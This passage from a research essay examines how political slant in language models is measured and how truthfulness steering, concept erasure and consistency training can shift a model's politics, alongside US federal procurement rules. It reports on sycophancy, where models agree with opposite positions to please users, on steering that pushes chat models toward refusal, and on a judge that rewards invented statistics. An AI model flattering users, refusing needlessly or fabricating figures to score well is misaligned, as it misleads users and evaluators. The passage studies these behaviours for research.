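Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points. For immigration, one version mentioned pressure on public services and another mentioned economic growth. These versions make different claims, so a model may partly be responding to the argument rather than imitating the speaker. The loaded terms are not exact synonyms either, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge.

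An audit based on matched pairs can easily confuse wording with position, because left-leaning statements usually use left-leaning language. An auditor could separate the two by writing each position in both sides' vocabulary, which turns each pair into four statements, and averaging each position's scores across the two wordings. Comparing the scores for the two wordings of the same position would also show whether truth training had tied the model's scores to one group's style.

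### Judging slant by users or by other models

Researchers can also measure slant by asking people who read the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, they perceived nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the greatest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Hall describes a later round, from the summer of 2025, in which Grok had the strongest left slant.

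These ratings cover whole prose answers, so they can reflect tone and selective emphasis that a multiple-choice score misses. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, users rated the answers as less biased and better, and were more willing to trust them. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant. He discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes such models.

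Perceived slant isn't a measure of accuracy, though. Hall acknowledges that a false answer can seem neutral and a true one can seem slanted. If many people on one side believe a false claim, they may well see a correct answer as biased, and a company that trained its model to remove all perceived slant would be training it to accommodate popular errors. The ratings are more useful for the death penalty than for vaccine safety. Even on the death penalty they have a limit because, as Harrison notes, a studiously neutral model may reinforce the status quo.

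Surveys on this scale are expensive, so companies mostly use AI models as judges. OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of their own models in late 2025. According to Hall, OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of political bias, while Anthropic aims for "even-handedness" and has released its test for others to use. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 gives separate results for even-handedness, presenting opposing perspectives, and refusals. Separate results are more informative than one left–right score, because a model could refuse requests from both sides equally often and still argue better for one side.

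Both companies had their own models judge the answers, and Hall objects that a model may fail to notice a slant it shares. He reports that AI judges' ratings of slant often differ from those of the American public. One-sided truth labels create a similar problem, in which the model whose mistakes match the judge's gets the best score. Using judges from several developers would help only if their slants differed, but most models researchers have tested lean the same way.

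### Truth-seeking and neutrality in US federal contracts

The choice between symmetry and accuracy now has legal consequences in the United States. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

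The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, such as publishing a model's system prompt and evaluations. If a vendor breaks the contract and fails to correct the problem, it must pay for the model's removal.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, changes made to comply with other governments' rules, and the results of bias tests such as "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". The memo sets no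 passing score for these tests. It omits the words "such as DEI" when it restates the order's neutrality principle. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Agencies have since written the requirements into their own rules in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May that applies both principles to its contracts. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that an October memo to the Pentagon's buyers described compliance as mandatory and included template contract language.

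The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, shifted its AI contract clause toward accuracy. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped a ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" from the draft after public comments. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to ensure their models answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. But the government may still test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Vendors must also report material changes within seven days if they materially increase bias or make answers less truthful. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, states that the clause took effect on 19 October and that a formal rulemaking will follow.

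In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, made a separate proposal that would reach beyond government purchases. It said that companies whose chatbots give answers reflecting "ideological objectives" may be breaking consumer law. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that this could include companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, describes the theory that customers expect the most accurate answers possible, so a company deceives them if it steers a chatbot toward other goals without saying so. He objects that the proposal identifies no deceived customer and ignores Supreme Court rulings on free speech. The proposal also depends on regulators being able to tell when a model has departed from accuracy, which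 requires the kind of labelled claims that most audits lack.

Truth-seeking and neutrality can coexist in principle, because an accurate answer does not manipulate anyone in favour of a dogma. They conflict when an agency measures neutrality with matched pairs that contain factual claims, and one side's claims are true more often. An accurate model will then show a gap between the sides, which its developer can close only by adding errors. Vought's memo does not specify which principle should prevail in that case. An agency could avoid the conflict by measuring error rates on factual claims and symmetry on value questions, which the memo does not prohibit.

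An automated search for ideological vocabulary could penalize a truthful answer and would miss an omission of accurate information. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI, but whether employers treat identical applications differently by race is a factual question. A truthful answer has to report the evidence, including its weaknesses, even if it uses one of those terms. The order also objects to suppressing factual information about race or sex, so a model that withheld accurate but uncomfortable crime statistics would violate it too.

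The exception for judgements that users ask for could also cause problems. A user who writes "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" has arguably invited a conservative answer, and a progressive Democrat has invited a progressive one. Adapting to the user may satisfy the neutrality principle when the question is about values. But if the model also changes its answer about whether voter fraud decided an election, it violates truth-seeking for at least one of the two users.

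Finally, the neutrality principle forbids developers from "intentionally" building in partisan judgements, but entanglement would produce a political lean that nobody intended. The system prompt would contain no sign of it, and the developer could truthfully say it had trained the model only to be accurate. To detect the lean, an auditor would have to compare the model before and after truthfulness training, scoring facts and values separately. Vought does not ask vendors for this comparison in his memo.

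## Can truthfulness be raised without moving a model's politics?

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used activation steering to reduce hallucination, or unsupported statements, in three small open models. It compared how often the models agreed with left-leaning statements from TwinViews before and after steering. The shift ranged from 25 percent toward the right to 28 percent toward the left, depending on the model.

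This is the closest experiment so far to steering toward truth and measuring the effect on politics, but it isn't a clean test. In part of the hallucination test, the model must answer from a text that contradicts known facts, so steering for that part rewards following the text over telling the truth. The steering also reduced hallucination only modestly. The direction of the political shift depended on the model, so the result gives little support to the idea that models in general link truth with one side. Each model may have its own link between truth and politics, or strong steering may just disrupt the answers. Either way, developers can't assume that a truthfulness method will leave a model's politics unchanged.

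### Balancing the examples

The simplest remedy is to choose examples in which truth is unrelated to politics. A single pair of statements on a political subject can't do this. "Average global temperatures have risen since 1900" is true and mostly suits the left, while the same sentence with "fallen" is false and mostly suits the right. In the earlier calculation, u was the model's own direction for truth and v was the partisan direction. If v points left, subtracting the false statement's activation from the true statement's gives 2u + 2v.

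A second pair can cancel the political part. "Nuclear power stations emit less carbon dioxide than coal power stations" is true and suits supporters of nuclear power, who are more often on the right. Changing "less" to "more" makes it false and suited to their opponents. This pair gives 2u − 2v, so averaging the two pairs leaves 2u.

A developer who already has an unbalanced set can weight it instead. Suppose half the statements are true and half are false, and one group supplies 70 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones. Each of that group's true statements gets a weight of 0.71 (0.25 / 0.35), and each of its false ones gets 1.67 (0.25 / 0.15). The weights are reversed for the other group. Because the rarer examples count for more, a few wrong labels among them do more damage.

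Source and style also need to be balanced. Two truth values, two political sides, two kinds of source and two styles make 16 combinations, and the dataset needs examples of each. Statements from official reports would have to be false as often as those from tweets, so someone would have to write most of the false report statements for the dataset.

People across the political spectrum should also accept the labels. This excludes the most disputed claims, which would be a serious loss in an audit but is a smaller one here, because the examples only have to show the model what true statements have in common. It does, however, bring back the problem from Jayabahu's game. On claims that everyone accepts, "true" always coincides with "what everyone says", so a probe could be tracking either. Some examples should therefore be settled facts that many people on both sides get wrong.

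Balancing works for steering, fine-tuning and reward models because all three learn from examples, but it does not remove any overlap between u and v inside the model. A developer fine-tuning on long answers would also have to balance which accurate points the answers emphasise, as the economics answers of Graham and colleagues showed.

### Subtracting the partisan part

An overlap inside the model calls for a change to the direction itself. If d is the truth direction and v is the partisan direction with length 1, the developer can steer along

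d' = d − (d · v)v

Suppose that u and v have a cosine of 0.2 and that unbalanced examples have added more of v, so that d = u + 0.4v. Then d · v = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and

d' = u + 0.4v − 0.6v = u − 0.2v

Steering along d' leaves the reading along v unchanged, because d' · v = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. It still moves the activation 0.96 units toward truth, slightly less than the 1.08 units for the original direction. The subtraction removes the effects of both unbalanced examples and overlap.

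The subtraction only works if v is right. Tam derived two partisan directions from the same tweets, which shows how much v can depend on the method. If a developer's estimate of v has a cosine of 0.7 with the direction the model actually uses, and the error is unrelated to truth, the subtraction removes only 0.7², or about half, of the tilt.

A more troublesome error arises when the texts used to find v differ in accuracy between the parties. Suppose u and v are at right angles, but the group that v points toward writes 70 percent of the true statements and 30 percent of the false ones. The difference between the groups' mean activations is then proportional to v + 0.4u, which contains some truth. Subtracting that direction from d = u + 0.4v leaves

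d' ≈ 0.72(u − 0.4v)

For each unit of movement toward truth, the tilt is as large as before but favours the other group. The developer has to compare the groups separately among true statements and among false ones, so that accuracy can't contribute to the difference. Tam's congressional tweets have party labels but no truth labels, so they couldn't be used for this comparison.

### Removing party from the activations

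The subtraction changes only the steering vector. A more drastic method also removes the partisan part of the model's activations, which could change the politics the model had before steering. Tam did this at layer 18 by setting the component along the partisan direction to zero.

The results were uneven. The model described Bernie Sanders neutrally, as a senator from Vermont, and gave both benefits and drawbacks of a higher minimum wage. But it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative framing, and its answers on repealing Obamacare and expanding the Supreme Court still had a left-leaning framing.

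Tam offers three explanations. The model's politics may be spread throughout its weights instead of lying along one direction. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which the probe found only the main one. Or later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from other information. The examples don't show which is more likely. Tam's sparse autoencoder results give the second some support, since 64 features per tweet captured slightly less of the partisan signal at layer 18 than the full activation did (an AUC of 0.911 against 0.935).

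Another, simpler problem may be that zero isn't neutral. The instruction-trained model in *The Neutral Mask* gave balanced answers when its scores were slightly on the Republican side, so setting the component to zero would push it slightly left. One method in *SteeringSafety* avoids this by moving the component to a chosen reference value. For politics, the natural value would be the midpoint between the two parties' averages.

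If one direction isn't enough, a developer can remove more. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes an early method that trains a classifier to predict the unwanted property, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. A later method needs only one step. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear edit P hides a property from every linear classifier exactly when

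PΣ = 0

where Σ is the covariance between the activations and the property's label. For two parties, this means that the edit must give both parties the same average activation. LEACE finds the edit that does so with the least change to the activations.

### The cost when facts and sides are correlated

Equal averages are the wrong target if one party's statements really are true more often. In that case, no edit can make the parties' averages equal both overall and within the true and false statements separately while keeping any linear signal of truth. This follows from a general result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026).

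The reason is short. Let m_T be the average truth reading for true statements and m_F the average for false ones, and suppose that neither depends on party. If a share q of a party's statements are true, its overall average is

m_F + q(m_T − m_F)

Two parties with different values of q can have the same average only if m_T = m_F, in which case the reading no longer separates true from false.

This is the same conflict as the one between the symmetry and accuracy standards, but inside the model. The table shows how large it is in the earlier toy model when u and v are at right angles, the noise has variance 1, and truth and group have a correlation of 0.4, with the first group supplying 70 percent of the true statements. The best linear probe then classifies statements from what is left.

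| Edit | Statements classified correctly | True statements rejected, first group | True statements rejected, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 12% | 22% |
| Equal averages within true and within false statements | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| Equal averages overall | 77% | 29% | 10% |

Without an edit, the probe uses group membership as evidence of truth and more often misclassifies true statements from the less accurate group. Equalising the groups' overall average scores lowers accuracy by eight points and reverses this disparity. The only truth score that remains is t − 0.4g, which subtracts just enough from the more accurate group's scores to cancel its lead. Equalising the averages separately for true and false statements lowers accuracy by about one point and makes the groups' error rates equal.

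He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that does the latter. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which often accompanies that diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, it helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly correlated. These tests all used image models, so its value for truth and party is a prediction from the mathematics. It also needs examples labelled for both truth and party, and a developer who has those could balance them instead.

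These guarantees cover only linear classifiers, but a language model's later layers are not linear. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) points out that if a model stores a property in a non-linear way, a linear edit may have to remove extra dimensions that also contain unrelated information. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that even a linear classifier can recover an erased property when it chooses among many classes instead of two. A language model's last step is such a choice, among tens of thousands of tokens, so erased partisanship could still affect which words the model writes.

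### Steering that depends on the input

Each of these methods uses a single direction for every input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *IDEEA* that true answers form several clusters in activation space, such as confident assertions, careful hedges and refusals. They argue that one average direction tends to push a model into whichever cluster it reaches most easily. For chat models, this is often refusal.

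IDEEA works on individual attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, it sorts the activations for truthful and untruthful answers separately, into two to six clusters each. It then pairs each untruthful cluster with a truthful one, choosing the pairing in which the directions between paired clusters agree best. During generation, it steers along the direction closest to the current activation. A second version uses the direction of the nearest cluster instead.

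The first version raised the combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA by an average of 34 percent across six models. Inference-time intervention, which uses a single direction per head, raised it by 16 percent. Most of the first version's gain came from informativeness. On average, the share of true answers rose only from 87 to 90 percent, while the share of informative answers rose from 73 to 85 percent. In Llama 2 7B, the combined score rose from 0.57 to 0.79 even though true answers became slightly less common. The method's main achievement is therefore making models more truthful without making them refuse to answer.

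Wang and colleagues also steered political leaning as a separate target. They gave Llama 3 8B left-leaning statements from TwinViews and measured how often it turned them into right-leaning ones. The rate rose from 12 percent without steering to 51 percent with IDEEA, compared with 46 percent for the best method that used one steering direction. The margins of error on the last two figures overlap. They tested only shifts from left to right, so the results don't show whether the model moves as easily the other way.

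These results show that the same technique can control either property, but they don't show that it can change one without affecting the other. Wang and colleagues also steered Llama 3 8B toward truth, so the missing test would only require running that model on the political statements. The test matters because IDEEA might tilt the model politically only on political questions. This could happen if one cluster of true examples came mostly from one community, and IDEEA applied that cluster's direction to political questions but a different one to questions about chemistry. Balancing the examples as a whole wouldn't prevent this, so the developer would have to check the balance within each cluster.

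A related option is conditional steering, included in *SteeringSafety*, which steers a model only when the input resembles the kind of question that needs it. This could steer the model toward truth on factual questions but not on questions of value. But it would not prevent a political shift on disputed factual questions, where truth and politics are most likely to be entangled.

### Training for consistent treatment

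Consistency training targets a model's answers directly, without using its internal directions. In May 2026, researchers applied it to Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, using about 1,000 prompts.

Half of the prompts ask how good or bad a position held by one political side is, such as strict gun control or gun rights. A judge model scores how fully each answer does what the user asked, so the model loses reward if it argues willingly for one side and hedges for the other. The other half ask the model to describe a political topic. Another model has already written two answers to each of these prompts, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge places the new answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5 and gives the highest score for neutrality at 3. A separate reward for reaching a real conclusion discourages the model from avoiding slant by saying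 nothing.

The researchers measured consistency with 50 opposed pairs, such as labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce. Consistency rose from 21 to 62 percent in tone and framing, and from 52 to 95 percent in helpfulness. The model's score on Anthropic's separate test of even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent. Instructions alone worked less well. Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness made Claude Opus 4.7 more consistent in tone (39 to 51 percent) but less consistent in helpfulness (64 to 52 percent).

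The results depend on AI judges and on the choice of pairs. With a different judge, consistency in tone reached only 45 percent. Some pairs are also poorly matched. One sets affirmative action against meritocracy, though many supporters of affirmative action would say they believe in merit too.

Consistency training could offset a political shift caused by truth training, but only by moving the model's politics again. In a test of choices between US policies, consistency training moved Qwen3-14B from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where a simulated Kamala Harris scored −9.6 and a simulated Mitt Romney 9.5. The model remained on the left, but considerably closer to the centre.

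The effect on accuracy is a bigger concern. The model's general helpfulness held up, but the helpfulness judge rewards specific dates and statistics without being told to check them, so a model could score well with invented ones. The midpoint between two slanted answers is also a poor target for a factual question, because one side may be right. The instructions for writing the slanted answers forbid incorrect claims, which reduces this risk. But the method still trains toward the symmetry standard, so a developer who uses it should measure error rates on each side's factual claims before and after training.

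### Testing both sides

A test that covers only one side of an issue can make any of these methods look more precise than it is. Buchan (2026) shows how in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, which examines steering against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Buchan computed a direction from the difference between Llama 3 8B's activations when it disagreed and when it agreed, then added that direction to the model's activations during generation. For each of 25 topics, a user stated one position in one conversation and the opposite position in another.

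Even before steering, testing both positions helped distinguish flattery from a stable preference. The model agreed 90 percent of the time when the user said books are better than films, and it usually disagreed when the user preferred films, so it had a stable preference for books. On cats and dogs, it agreed with both positions, which looks like flattery.

Steering cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89 percent. It also cut agreement with correct statements of settled fact by 20 percent, so the model became less willing to confirm that the Earth is round. A test with only false statements would have missed this harm, because the model hardly ever agreed with claims such as a flat Earth, with or without steering. The steering direction partly represented disagreement in general. With a more neutral prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with correct facts fell from 100 to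 70 percent.

The same mistake is easy to make with politics. Suppose that truth steering lowers agreement with right-leaning statements from 50 to 30 percent. That looks like a shift to the left. If agreement with the matching left-leaning statements falls from 70 to 50 percent, however, the lean hasn't changed and the model has only become more disagreeable. Two numbers separate these effects:

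change in lean = (Δ_L − Δ_R) / 2

change in general agreement = (Δ_L + Δ_R) / 2

where Δ_L and Δ_R are the changes in agreement with left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In this example both changes are −20 points, so the lean changes by zero and general agreement by −20.

A full test of a truthfulness method also needs different kinds of statement.

| Test items | Expected result if only truthfulness improves |
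|---|---|
| Plain facts, written in each side's style | More correct answers, by the same amount in both styles |
| Checkable political claims, both true and false from each side | Fewer errors on each side's claims |
| Matched statements of value | No more change than a control causes |

The control matters because disrupting a model's answers can by itself shift its measured politics. Suppose a model agrees with 80 percent of left-leaning statements, and a strong push makes a quarter of its answers random. Agreement falls to 72.5 percent (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50), which looks like a move to the right but comes only from the randomness. Some of the shifts that Siu and colleagues found could have arisen this way.

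For steering, the control can be a random direction. In Buchan's experiment, the gap between the effects on sycophantic and factual agreement was 75 points for the real direction and 7 for a random one, so the pattern did not come from disruption alone. The control should disturb the model as much as the real intervention does, and adding a vector of equal length doesn't guarantee that. *SteeringSafety* includes a better measure, the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. Siu and colleagues used it to discard settings that changed answers to ordinary requests too much, but a researcher could also use it to match the strength of the two interventions. For fine-tuning, the control would be the same amount of training toward an unrelated goal, such as politeness.

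Combining all side effects into one score would hide how far a model's politics moved and in which direction. Siu and colleagues summarise them as the root mean square of the changes on every other test, which ignores direction. If politics moved 28 points to the left or right and scores on 15 other tests didn't change, the combined score would be 28 / √16 = 7 points.

Averages over many statements can mislead in a similar way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that steering can help on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. A political average near zero could therefore combine a left shift on unions with a right shift on the death penalty, so researchers should report each topic separately. If steering flips one answer in five for reasons unrelated to politics, a test needs about 500 statements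 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a net shift of 6 points, and testing ten topics separately would take about 5,000.
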